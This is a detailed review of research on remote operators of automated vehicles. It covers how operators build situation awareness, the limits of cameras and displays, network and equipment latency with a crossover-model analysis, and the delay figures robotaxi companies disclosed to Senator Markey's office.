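An operator answering a request may know nothing about the road, and laboratory studies do not always reproduce this. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) tested 25 people at the Technical University of Munich on a remote driving desk with a car seat, a steering wheel and three 55-inch screens. The participants dealt with situations that an automated driving system might hand over, such as a box rolling across the road, pedestrians getting off a bus and a faulty level crossing. To keep people engaged and avoid restarting the simulation, the researchers placed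 these events close together on one route, so participants had already travelled the road leading up to each one. The experiment was about delay and picture quality, not the time needed to understand a scene.

Taking over a moving vehicle is harder because the operator has to understand the scene before the vehicle reaches the difficulty. Hans and Walter think a vehicle could request a remote driver in advance for a recurring complex situation, such as a junction its software cannot yet handle. They expect that when another road user causes the difficulty, there will usually be too little time to hand over, and the vehicle will have to stop.

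The distances in the table show how early the vehicle would have to send such a request. If the remote driver needs 12 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 30 mph must send it at least 161 metres before the junction, and earlier still to allow time to find a free driver and open the connection. Lu and colleagues point out that the range of a car's sensors limits how much notice it can give. A vehicle can give more notice of a known junction because it can find it on a map long before its cameras can detect it.

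Most of these experiments tested members of the public. Evidence from trained people comes mainly from Ole Hans and colleagues. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 183 occasions when a safety driver intervened during real remote driving in Las Vegas. Hans's employer, Vay, trains its remote drivers in a structured programme. But the drivers in this study drove continuously, so they already knew the scene when something went wrong. Hans and Walter leave to future research the question of when a remote driver can safely take over an automated vehicle without stopping it.

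Training may shorten the time operators need to orient themselves, though it is unclear by how much. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people who drove more often placed the cars more accurately and judged their speeds better, but frequent driving differs from practice at remote work. *Situation awareness during the live operation of remote vehicles*, a UKRI research project at Royal Holloway, lists the effect of growing expertise as something researchers still need to understand.

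A remote assistant who answers one narrow question needs to know less. If the vehicle can still avoid collisions by itself, the assistant does not have to follow the speed of every car. Mutzenich tested something close to this task with 52 drivers from a university participant pool and the local area. They watched 360-degree videos from a stationary car and pressed a button to send it forward, left, right or backwards, without having to carry out the manoeuvre. They decided faster and more accurately with a headset than with a monitor.

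Four researchers independently reviewed 90 videos for this experiment and rejected 22 because the correct choice was open to dispute. The videos showed ordinary British streets with roadworks, closed gates and parked cars, so a company's trained assistants will probably disagree about some requests too.

Lu and colleagues cite research on how well radiologists detect cancer from a brief look. Radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones, compared with 98% and 74% when they had unlimited time. A trained person can therefore detect a lot at a glance but misses much of what is hard to see. The comparison with remote assistance is only rough, because street scenes move, unlike X-rays. It still suggests caution about Waymo's statement that its agents respond in "a matter of seconds" on average, which does not show how much of that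 time they spend looking.

### Watching or waiting for a call

A company can avoid making an operator assess an unfamiliar scene by having someone watch the vehicle all the time. When a problem arises, that person already knows the street layout and how traffic is moving. They may also notice errors that trigger no request for help, such as the vehicle driving into a closed lane.

People are poor at watching a system that rarely fails. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on drivers of automated cars, attributes their loss of awareness to poor vigilance, over-reliance on the system and low mental engagement. The problem gets worse when drivers have something else to do. A remote operator watching a robotaxi drive normally for an hour has the same reasons to lose concentration.

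The evidence about passive watching is somewhat mixed. Lu and colleagues cite one study in which people remembered hazardous cars better as drivers than as passengers, and another in which drivers detected hazards more slowly than people who only watched a video. Driving keeps a person involved but also takes up some of their attention. Neither result settles how well someone watches after several hours.

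People monitoring automated vehicles may also intervene when they do not need to. Bogg and Birrell, in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*, tested a display for people monitoring several vehicles. A timer showed when a vehicle was stationary, and a visual alert appeared ten seconds after it stopped. Participants made fewer unnecessary interventions with the alert. Vehicles often stop for a few seconds just to wait for traffic, and the alert gave people a reason to wait before acting.

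Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as a requirement of both remote assistance and remote driving, since an operator has to assess the vehicle's data before acting on it. The operator need not watch the whole trip, however. A company could connect them shortly before a known difficulty, such as a junction, and have them watch the approach. If the vehicle were travelling at 30 mph, the operator would have to start watching 268 metres before the junction to see 20 seconds of the approach. They would begin with a fair idea of the traffic, without spending the rest of the shift watching uneventful roads.

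This compromise works only for problems that the vehicle or the company can predict. For unexpected problems, the choice is still between watching and waiting for a request. Watching has little value unless the operator can act on what they see. If a company's vehicles accept advice only after requesting it, a watcher who sees one heading for a closed lane can't stop it. Watching also costs more because each person can look after fewer vehicles.

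### Aids to orientation

Studies have measured benefits from some aids, though mostly for drivers inside a car. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey of research, reports that an early warning to start monitoring the road improved drivers' awareness. Spoken guidance towards the relevant parts of the scene also helped. A remote workstation could similarly alert the operator before the vehicle stops and announce which side the problem is on.

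Replaying the last few seconds, as Waymo's agents can, gives the operator some of the history that a driver would have. It can show that a van has just pulled up or that a pedestrian has walked behind it. Judging by Lu and colleagues' figures, ten seconds of video should be enough to learn roughly where the other vehicles are. But the street keeps changing during the replay. Ten seconds of video played at double speed takes five seconds to watch, and in that time a vehicle at 30 mph travels another 67 metres. Replay therefore suits a stopped vehicle much better than a moving one. Even with a stopped vehicle, the operator has to return to the live picture before answering.

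When a request for help includes a reason, the operator does not have to guess why the vehicle stopped. A message such as "Cones across both lanes" immediately directs them to the right part of the street. Highlighting can also direct them to objects, for example by drawing a box around each cone. However, both aids come from the vehicle's own software. If the software has missed a road worker standing among the cones, it will not draw a box around the worker, and the operator may conclude from this that nobody is there.

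A handover checklist can reduce this risk by making the operator look beyond the highlighted area. It might include people close to the vehicle, traffic from behind, temporary signs and anyone directing traffic. Five checks of two seconds each would add only ten seconds to a stopped vehicle's wait, but a vehicle moving at 30 mph would travel the same 134 metres as before in that time. Checklists can also become routine, and operators may tick the boxes without looking.

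More information does not always help. Mutzenich warns that aids which add information also add to the operator's workload. In the experiment with 94 drivers, adding a rear-view picture lowered the scores slightly, and adding sound made no significant difference. However, the researchers had chosen questions that people could answer without the rear view, so the extra picture could distract them without providing anything they needed. Operators do need to see behind a vehicle when they are about to reverse it, so the result is a better argument for showing the rear view when it matters than for leaving it out.

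Remote drivers do not feel the vehicle move. A moving seat or platform could reproduce some of that motion, but DLR (2025) found no measurable benefit from this feedback in slow remote driving.

### Questions that suggest an answer

The wording of a request can also affect what the operator notices. An operator asked "Do the cones close the left lane?" may focus on the cones and that lane, answer correctly, and miss a police officer on the right who is sending all traffic back. The question about the school bus in Austin was similarly narrow.

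In Mutzenich's pilot study, with 12 drivers, one question gave away so much information that people could answer it without seeing the video: "Why might the sun present a hazard in the next few seconds?" The researchers also rewrote yes-or-no questions, because a guess would be right half the time. A remote assistant can likewise give a correct yes-or-no answer without having understood the scene, and a company that counts only correct answers would not notice.

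Open questions can also draw answers that are true but not useful. When the pilot asked "What was unusual about the bus stop you passed on your left?", the researchers expected people to say that a car had parked in it. Some correctly answered that it was a wooden hut, and the researchers eventually replaced the question. Such an answer would be even less useful to a vehicle's software, which needs information about which lane is open and can do little with a general description of the street.

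A company could ask the operator what is blocking the vehicle before showing the software's interpretation or its proposed path. If the operator's answer differs from the software's, the operator has a reason to look again. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, so it makes most sense when the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe and a wrong answer could send it into the path of other people.

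## What cameras and screens leave out

A remote operator has to judge a street from a screen, which shows much less than a driver in the vehicle would perceive. *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (Chen, Haas and Barnes, 2007) reviewed more than 150 papers on the remote control of robots. It linked poor performance to low video bandwidth, low frame rates, delay, flat pictures, unfamiliar viewpoints, switching between views, and the loss of proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a report for the US Army, had already described many of the experiments. Many of the robots and simulators had much poorer pictures than a robotaxi can send, so measurements from these experiments are only a rough guide to today's systems.

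### From the lens to the screen

Engineers place a robotaxi's cameras mainly to suit its software. The cameras differ in direction, field of view, frame rate and exposure (Georg, 2024, *Konzeption und Langzeittest der Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstelle für die Teleoperation von automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, doctoral thesis, Technical University of Munich). Robot operators do better when the camera sits high and the picture includes part of the robot, because they can judge gaps against it. But a camera on a car's roof or bumper may not show the bonnet.

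The lens determines the field of view, the angle that the picture covers. In an experiment Georg describes, people drove faster and more accurately with a 55-degree view than with 29 or 94 degrees. They preferred the widest view for avoiding obstacles, but its perspective made them uncomfortable.

A wide lens shows more of the sides of the street than a narrow one, but in less detail because it spreads the same number of pixels over a larger area. Georg cites a finding that a face must fill at least 17 by 17 pixels before everyone recognises it as a face. Near the centre of a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a face 15 cm across reaches that size at about 16 metres with a 55-degree lens, but only at about 8 metres with a 94-degree lens. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 16 metres in 1.2 seconds. Seeing which way the person is looking takes even more pixels.

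Cameras also handle strong contrasts less well than the eye. When a car faces a low sun, a pedestrian in the shade may appear as only a dark shape. Chen and colleagues report that the cameras on rescue and military robots sometimes failed to adjust when the light changed, and that mud or moisture covered their lenses. Newer cameras can combine several exposures, but an office monitor still cannot reproduce the difference in brightness between sunlight and shade.

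The vehicle then has to compress the video, because uncompressed video from one high-definition camera at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, far more than a mobile connection can reliably carry. The system can save data by sending fewer frames, fewer pixels or fewer shades. The table shows results on frame rate collected by Chen and colleagues, alongside the distance a vehicle travels between frames.

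| Frames per second | Result | Distance between frames at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Operators may judge speed and motion less well | More than 1.3 m |
| 8 | Lowest rate that one group recommended for steering ground robots | 1.7 m |
| 5 to 6 | Remote control became significantly worse | 2.2 to 2.7 m |
| Below 3 | Remote control became almost impossible | More than 4.5 m |

Not every study found that low frame rates make remote driving worse. In one, people drove ground vehicles just as well at 7.5 frames a second as at 30. A good modern connection stays well above the rates that caused problems in other studies, so frame rate matters mainly when the network is weak.

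Georg tested how picture quality affected 29 volunteers, who watched recorded street scenes in four weekly sessions and answered questions after each scene. They noticed 78% of the relevant road users in the better video and 73% in the poorer one, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were significantly worse at judging whether the car could safely continue when they watched the poorer video. Georg attributes this to distant objects, which are often needed to predict what will happen but cover few pixels and blur first. An operator with a degraded picture may therefore describe the nearby scene correctly and still misjudge whether it is safe to continue.

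Software at the operator's desk arranges the pictures. Shi and colleagues note that the software may also modify the sensor data before displaying it. One option is stitching, which bends and blends overlapping pictures into a single panorama. Without it, a cyclist can appear in two pictures at once. *Driving from a Distance* (Tener and Lanir, 2022) recommends stitching, based on a study with experts.

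Georg's results give this advice little support. Volunteers with a stitched picture on monitors noticed 73% of road users, compared with 79% for those with separate pictures, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The stitched group reported the highest workload in the first session and the lowest in the last, so they may have needed practice. Georg thinks the number, placement and field of view of the cameras probably matter more than how the screen presents their pictures.

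### Speed, distance and slope

A single camera does not measure depth directly, so the operator has to infer it from clues such as the size of a familiar object. These clues work poorly close to the vehicle, where a parked van may fill the whole picture. People also judge distances to be shorter in virtual scenes than in real ones. According to Chen and colleagues, this error was the same whether the scene used photographs or simple wireframe drawings, so sharper video alone is unlikely to remove it. An operator who underestimates distances may reject a gap that the vehicle could use.

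Drivers rely heavily on the edges of the picture to judge speed. With a narrow view, they are worse at judging their speed, the time left before a collision and the start of a sharp bend. Squeezing a wide view onto a normal screen makes the same speed look faster, and drivers usually slow down. A speedometer on the screen corrects an operator's impression of their own speed, but not of how fast another car is approaching.

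Two cameras side by side can restore some depth by sending a separate picture to each eye. People hit fewer obstacles with this setup in one driving experiment, but it did not help people operating a ship's crane in a different study. For a ground robot avoiding obstacles, *Monoscopic vs. Stereoscopic Views and Display Types in the Teleoperation* (2021) reports the best results from a two-camera view in a headset, although participants still had difficulty with moving objects. Two-camera video can double the data the vehicle must send, and Georg notes that such cameras are becoming rarer on automated vehicles. Tener and Lanir's study supports an aid that doesn't need a second camera, a line on the video that shows where the vehicle will go.

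Slopes are easy to miss because a camera fixed to a vehicle tilts with it. Chen and colleagues describe accidents at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where remote drivers mistook evenly sloping ground for level ground and did not realise until their vehicles rolled over. In a later experiment, operators who could see the robot's tilt relative to gravity chose flatter and more direct routes. The same remedy should work for a car or tractor, which can measure its own tilt and display it.

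### The missing senses

A driver feels the steering wheel go light on ice and the bump when a tyre climbs a kerb. Remote operators may not get these warnings. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, a search robot got caught on a metal rod in the rubble, and its operator could not tell from the video why it had stopped.

According to *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), a workstation can inform an operator through sight, sound, touch and the sense of balance. Computer&Automation's *Remote controlled driving* describes a workstation at the Technical University of Munich where motors in the steering wheel reproduce the resistance a driver would feel, and the brake pedal responds to pressure. The monitors show pictures from five cameras behind the vehicle's windscreen.

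The German Aerospace Center's test of motion feedback and Mutzenich's test of added sound found no clear benefit, but neither rules one out. The motion test involved slow driving, which produces little motion to feel, and Mutzenich's questions were mostly about things people could see. Fairer tests would include an approaching siren or a wheel slipping on gravel.

Drivers also exchange glances with other people. A pedestrian at a crossing may look at the driver to check whether they have been seen, and the driver can nod or wave them across. On a remote operator's screen, the pedestrian's face may be only a few pixels wide. Better cameras would help the operator see the glance, but the pedestrian would still see an empty driver's seat.

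### Headsets and monitors

*Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues, 2023) compared a workstation with physical screens to a copy of it in virtual reality. A headset lets the operator look around by turning their head, which should make the scene easier to understand, but people using it strayed 22.5% further from the prescribed path and missed 7.6% more alerts. Their workload was 16.5% higher, and they reported more simulator sickness. After a further test with 24 people, the researchers concluded that these drawbacks outweighed benefits such as better concentration. In a third test, also with 24 people, participants' comments suggested that newer headsets could catch up with physical screens.

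Georg found no significant difference in situation awareness between the headset and monitor groups. Of the 29 participants who then tried all the displays, 16 still preferred the headset, mostly because its angles were realistic and they could look over their shoulder.

The results that favour headsets come mainly from vehicles that are standing still, as in Mutzenich's experiment. Georg describes another study in which people with headsets were quicker than people using a laptop and trackpad to find out why a parked automated car could not continue, though Georg considers the comparison unfair. The pattern still makes sense, because someone investigating a stopped car needs to look in every direction, whereas someone steering looks mostly ahead and is more likely to feel sick when the picture moves and their body doesn't.

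### What companies show their operators

Zoox's letter to Senator Markey describes a tool that shows its staff what the driving system detects, including sound, and its planned actions. Motional's agents can access only the sensors and cameras that cover the vehicle's surroundings. The lack of pictures and sound from the cabin protects passengers' privacy, but agents cannot see a passenger about to open a door. Tesla sends its operators video, sound and data about the car. Waymo's agents see live video beside a three-dimensional drawing of the scene, and the company tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition.

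None of the companies' letters gives a frame rate, resolution or field of view, so outsiders can't compare these displays with the ones in the experiments.

### Showing the machine's interpretation

Showing sensor data on the screen can help an operator a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe a display that combined video with a three-dimensional picture of measured obstacle distances and a prediction of the robot's movement. People using it finished their route 17% faster than those with a standard display and had a fifth as many collisions. In a driving simulation that Georg reviews, boxes drawn around other vehicles using laser measurements seemed to help people judge distances.

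A measured distance is different from an interpretation, such as a label identifying a shape as a pedestrian or a line marking a lane as open. If the software classifies steam from a manhole as a solid object, the drawing shows an obstacle in the road while the video shows steam. An operator who trusts the drawing will send the car around the obstacle, perhaps into the opposite lane, repeating the error they were supposed to correct.

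Chen and colleagues warn that striking information on one display can cause an operator to neglect other sources and misjudge the situation. They also cite research suggesting that automation that is right only 60% to 70% of the time may not improve performance.

A robotaxi's software usually identifies objects correctly on an ordinary street, but it requests help mostly when its confidence is low. Software that correctly identifies 999 objects in 1,000 might still be wrong about a third of the objects that prompt a request. Operators who learn to trust the software's drawing of the scene from its usual accuracy will trust it too much in these cases.

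Operators need to see the software's interpretation in order to correct it, so hiding it would not solve the problem. If Zoox's staff can see that a car's planned path swerves around a shadow, they know immediately what instruction to send. A better design would keep the unaltered video at least as prominent as the drawing, mark uncertain detections, and let the operator switch the boxes off. It could also draw the individual laser measurements instead of boxes, although these can crowd out the video. When Georg added them to a headset display, participants rated their overview of the scene lower.

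Even unaltered video is not a fully independent check on the software, because rain on a lens that hides a cyclist from the software will probably hide the cyclist from the operator too. Operators are most useful when the sensors have recorded the scene clearly but the software has misinterpreted it, as can happen with a police officer's gesture or an odd row of cones.

### When the remote view is better

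A remote operator can also see things a driver in the vehicle cannot. The pillars beside a windscreen can hide a pedestrian, and the bonnet hides the ground in front of the bumper. Cameras around the vehicle can cover these places and show every side at once. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, also works in the dark.

Cameras that show the ground beside the car can help remote drivers steer and stop more precisely. In Georg's second experiment, three experts from the university wore a headset and remotely drove a real car with such cameras around foam blocks on a closed course. They drove between two obstacles without touching them in eight of 12 attempts, and in ten of 12 when the display also included lidar data. In an earlier study without these cameras, other participants succeeded in at most 44% of attempts. The experts also stopped exactly on a painted line in seven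 of 12 attempts, or nine with lidar, while the earlier participants usually missed it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the experiment had only three drivers and compared them with a different group. The two extra successes with lidar in each task could easily be chance.

The experiment compared remote displays with each other and had no driver in the car, so it does not show that a remote operator can park better than a driver. That claim is most plausible for slow work close to the vehicle, such as squeezing past a van or checking for a child behind the car before reversing. But many ordinary cars now have parking cameras, and a driver who is still unsure can get out and look.

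The remote view is a much weaker substitute for being there when the vehicle is moving fast or the operator has to judge what other people intend to do. Adding cameras does not let the operator feel the tyres losing grip, and does little to help them judge how fast a distant car is approaching. At a busy junction, an operator may see every pedestrian around the vehicle and still not know who is about to step into the road.

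## Delay and loss of the connection

A remote operator sees the street slightly late, and the operator's response takes more time to reach the vehicle. This delay is called latency. Companies can report it one way or as a round trip, so a connection with a reported latency of 300 milliseconds one way may be twice as slow as one with the same figure for the round trip.

### Where the time goes

Before a remote driver can steer around a cyclist, the picture from the vehicle must reach the driver's screen. The driver then reacts and turns the wheel, the command travels back over the network, and motors in the vehicle turn the front wheels.

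Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed these steps on a research car in Luxembourg. They fitted motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's. They also put a small light in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the operator's screen. The table shows their breakdown for a commercial 5G network.

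| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the picture | 120 ms (estimate) |
| Car prepares the picture for sending | 39 ms |
| Network carries it to the operator | 15 ms |
| Operator's computer processes it | 11 ms |
| Monitor displays it | 8 ms |
| Operator reacts | Not included |
| Operator's steering wheel registers the movement | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
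| Network carries it to the car | 10 ms |
| Car's steering responds | 270 ms (estimate) |
| Total without the operator | About 500 ms |

The median total delay was 516 ms on 4G and 498 ms on 5G. The network accounts for only about 25 ms of the total, so a faster one would barely help this car. The two largest delays, from the camera and the steering, are less certain because the researchers could not measure them directly and estimated them from the time left over after the other steps. The car was also parked throughout, so the measurements exclude any delay from switching between mobile masts as a car moves.

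Other evidence suggests that equipment can cause most of the delay. The simulator that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues used had a delay of 413 ms before they added more, even though its video stayed on one workstation. They also cite a test of a different system in which a 4G network added a median of only 36 ms compared with a cable.

The operator's reaction time adds to this delay. People need a few tenths of a second for a routine steering correction and often a second or more to brake for something unexpected. With a one-second reaction and another half second of delay, a car at 30 mph travels 20 metres before it responds.

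### Typical delay, worst delay and variation

The average delay can hide the longest delays, which matter most. If a connection delays 99% of pictures by 100 ms and the rest by one second, the average is only 109 ms. But a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres in that second, while the operator looks at an old picture.

A "worst case" delay is hard to interpret without more detail. It could be the slowest message in a hundred or the slowest in a year, and in the true worst case the connection fails completely. It would be more useful to give the delay that 99.9% of messages stay under and how long periods of poor connection last.

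*Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, reports network measurements from cars driving around Germany. The median round trip over the network was about 55 ms, short enough for remote driving, but Neumeier concluded that large variation in the measurements would make it difficult to use such a system at all times. One possible remedy is "whitelisting", or permitting remote driving only on roads where the network has proved good enough.

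Variation in the delay may also make driving harder, because a driver can learn to allow for a delay only if it stays constant. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which remote operators coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Software can even out the delay by holding back pictures that arrive early, but every picture is then shown as late as the slow ones.

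### Why delay makes a driver weave

A driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, watches the result and corrects again. If the video reaches a remote driver late, the driver keeps steering to the right even though the car has already returned to the middle of the lane. The car overshoots, the driver notices this late as well, and the car begins to weave.

The crossover model, which the American engineers Duane McRuer and Henry Jex developed in the 1960s, describes when this happens. It treats the person and the vehicle as one system. People adapt to the machine they control so that the combined system, after a delay, reduces an error at a rate proportional to the error's size. The crossover frequency measures how quickly the driver corrects errors. At 2 radians per second, the driver starts removing an error at a rate that would clear it in half a second.

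The phase margin measures how far the system is from the point where corrections arrive so late that they reinforce the error:

phase margin = 90° − (crossover frequency × total delay × 57.3°)

The total delay is in seconds and includes the driver's own delay. The factor 57.3 converts radians to degrees. The car settles quickly after a correction if the margin is large, but swings from side to side several times first if it is small. If the margin is negative, the swings grow.

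A driver who corrects at 2 radians per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds from eye to hand has a comfortable phase margin of about 56°. A remote link with a 300 ms round trip raises the total delay to 0.6 seconds and cuts the margin to about 21°, so the car weaves noticeably. With a 600 ms round trip, the total delay is 0.9 seconds and the margin falls to −13°.

The driver can restore the margin by correcting more gently. At 1 radian per second, a total delay of 0.6 seconds again leaves a margin of 56°. But gentle corrections are enough only if errors build up slowly, so the driver also has to slow down. The model gives only an approximate limit because it describes a driver who reacts to errors as they appear, while real drivers also look ahead and begin to steer before a bend.

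In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found an extreme form of this adaptation in people using remote-controlled arms with delays like those of a signal sent to the Moon and back. The operators made a short movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next. This "move and wait" strategy avoids oscillation, because the operator never corrects an error that an earlier command is already removing. But each movement adds at least one full delay to the task. A remote driver can work this way when easing a car out of a tight space, but not in moving traffic.

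Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, showed that control can break down suddenly as delay increases. In 180 simulated runs, software at the remote end steered a car at 30 km/h (19 mph) using delayed video. With a one-way video delay of 150 ms, the car completed every route. At 225 ms, it swung from side to side and completed fewer than half. Adding delay to the steering commands made the failures worse, even when the video delay stayed the same.

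These figures don't apply directly to human drivers. The software reacted faster than a person could, but its steering settings were fixed, so it could not learn to steer more gently as a person would. The experiment suggests that a system that works well at one delay may fail after a fairly small increase, but it is weaker evidence for any particular limit.

Delay also matters when the vehicle is going straight, because the vehicle keeps moving while the operator waits. During a 300 ms round trip, it covers 0.27 metres at 2 mph, 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph.

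### The 300 ms limit

Discussions of remote driving often cite 300 ms as the delay at which it becomes unsafe. The usual source is an experiment that Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019, which Neumeier reprints in the thesis. Twenty-eight licensed drivers with an average age of 27, all new to remote driving, used a simulator with three monitors. They drove a slalom between pylons, followed a gently curving road and parked between other cars. The researchers added a delay of 0, 150 or 300 ms in each direction, or 0, 300 or 600 ms per round trip. The simulator itself added about 66 ms.

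| Median result | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in the slalom | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Sideways variation in the slalom | 1.07 m | 1.27 m | 1.41 m |
| Speed on the curving road | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Sideways variation on the curving road | 0.96 m | 1.07 m | 1.30 m |
| Workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13 |

The drivers kept their lane significantly worse only at a delay of 600 ms. At 300 ms they already drove the slalom more slowly, turned the wheel further and reported a higher workload, and they braked harder on the curving road. The slower driving would be expected from the crossover model. In the parking task, where the cars moved at about 4 km/h, delay made no significant difference.

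The researchers suggested that trained operators could probably cope with round-trip delays below 300 ms. This was a judgement, because they tested no trained operators and no constant delay between 0 and 300 ms. The experiment also included no other traffic. It shows that delay makes driving harder and that the harm depends on the task, but it does not show that driving suddenly becomes dangerous at 300 ms.

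It also tested whether a changing delay is worse than a constant one and found no clear evidence that it is. But the comparison is weak, because the drivers experienced the changing delay on a different road, where they drove considerably faster. Seventeen of the 28 drivers complained that the changing delay was unpredictable.

A later simulator study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that people could still drive with delays well above 300 ms. Its 25 participants drove with total delays of about 413, 500 and 700 ms. At 700 ms they changed steering direction more often than at 500 ms, but their average speed did not change significantly. They crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were so rare that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6 times. The study therefore can't show that the longer delay was safe, and it did not include a delay below 300 ms for comparison.

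Other proposed limits vary widely. Provost and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of 170 ms for remotely controlled robots. They also cite a study of computer games in which performance began to suffer at 100 ms and became unacceptable at 500 ms. Neumeier and colleagues cite an earlier driving study that put the maximum at 700 ms. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the tasks and speeds differed. A company that wants to use remote driving has to test its own system at the speeds it intends to use.

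### What the companies disclosed

In its letters to the seven companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also asked for their average and worst delays, both from a vehicle's request until a person begins to respond and from the person's action until the vehicle carries it out. Most of the figures the companies eventually gave cover only the time information takes to travel one way. The table combines the figures in the letters with those in the office's later report.

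| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

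The figures are hard to compare. Waymo's are medians, so half of its messages take longer. In its letter, Waymo defines latency as the time it takes to send information between agent and car, but does not specify whether this includes the time taken by the camera and video compression. Motional's figures probably differ by direction because video takes longer to prepare and send than a short instruction.

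The senator's report compares these one-way delays with research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but the 300 ms in Neumeier's experiment was a round trip. If Waymo's delay is the same in both directions, its typical round trip is about 300 ms from the American centres and 500 ms from the Philippines. Motional's is 380 ms. These round trips are long for steering a car, but neither company's staff steer. Tesla, whose staff may steer, published no delay figure.

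Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more, and that its American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office replies that the longer delay for the Philippines undermines this argument. Both are partly right. Light in an optical fibre takes about 56 ms to cover the 11,200 km from San Francisco to Manila, so distance accounts for at least half of the extra 100 ms. Within the United States, distance adds only a few milliseconds per 1,000 miles.

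### When advice can wait

Senator Markey argued in his original letters that the pictures and sound an operator receives may already be out of date, which could make any guidance unsafe. The companies reply that delay matters much less for advice than for steering. Zoox explains in its letter that staff do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. The senator acknowledges in his report that no research has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

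The companies are right that network delays of milliseconds matter little, since a person takes seconds to answer. If an answer takes five seconds, using a Waymo agent in the Philippines rather than the United States adds only about 0.2 seconds of that. A pedestrian walks about 30 cm in 0.2 seconds and seven metres in five seconds. The information becomes outdated mostly while the request waits for an agent and the agent studies the scene. Cutting the network delay would barely shorten this time, and pressing agents to answer faster could lead to more mistakes.

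Whether a late answer is still useful depends on the question. If a car has stopped safely and sends a question about which lane a row of cones closes, the answer will probably stay correct for several minutes. An answer about a traffic light, a police officer's hand signal or a gap in traffic may be wrong a second later. The vehicle's own check offers limited protection against outdated answers, because a vehicle that could not interpret the officer's first signal may also miss the second. The senator's report raises the possibility that outdated pictures contributed to the incident in which the Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, but gives no evidence that they did.

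Companies can reduce this risk by setting a time limit on each answer. May Mobility's letter mentions controls that prevent its vehicles from carrying out expired commands, though it doesn't give the time limit. Companies can also design the questions so that the answers stay correct for longer. For example, if an agent tells the car which traffic light applies to its lane, rather than that the light is green, the answer is still correct after the light changes. This works only if the car can read the colour itself.

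### Reducing the effects of delay

The most direct way to reduce delay is to use faster equipment. In the Luxembourg car, halving the camera and steering delays would save about 195 ms, far more than removing the network delay entirely. But faster equipment might mean replacing parts of the vehicle, and it does not help when the network connection is temporarily poor.

A predictive display compensates for the delay by drawing the vehicle where it will be when the operator's next command arrives. The software calculates this position from the commands already sent and the age of the picture. Neumeier cites an earlier study in which such a display helped remote drivers. The prediction is most reliable for the operator's own vehicle. It cannot show that a child has started running since the camera took the picture, and it becomes less accurate when the delay keeps changing.

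Lower speed gives the operator more room for error. Neumeier's thesis describes software that recommends a speed based on the current delay, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the braking distance and the curve of the road. In a simplified calculation, a driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 30 mph. With an extra half second of delay, the car has to slow to about 26 mph to stop in the same distance.

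That calculation covers only braking, and a remote driver may have to slow down much more to avoid weaving. A slow car can also be a hazard on a fast road. Speed limits on remote driving are therefore most useful for short moves, as with Tesla's 10 mph limit or the 2 mph limit on Waymo's shoulder tool.

A vehicle can also send each message over several mobile networks at once, so that the receiver can use whichever copy arrives first. If two networks each failed 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be down only 0.01% of the time. In practice the failures are often related, because a tunnel can block every network, a crowd can overload them all, and companies may share masts or power supplies. Using more networks also doesn't reduce the delay caused by a slow camera.

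If the operator sends a path instead of steering commands, the vehicle itself makes the rapid corrections needed to stay on the path, so delay on the link can't make it weave. The operator may still have drawn the path from an out-of-date picture, so the vehicle has to check that the way is clear. It must also be able to locate itself and follow a path. If a fault has disabled those functions, someone may have to steer it remotely or go to it in person.

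Operators also need to know how delayed their video is. Neumeier's simulator displayed the current level of delay in words and colours. Without such a display, an operator may mistake a frozen image of an empty road for live video.

### When the link fails

When the connection is lost, a remotely driven vehicle has no driver and needs an automatic system to take over at once. A vehicle that was only receiving remote assistance still has its own driving system, so it loses only the help it had requested.

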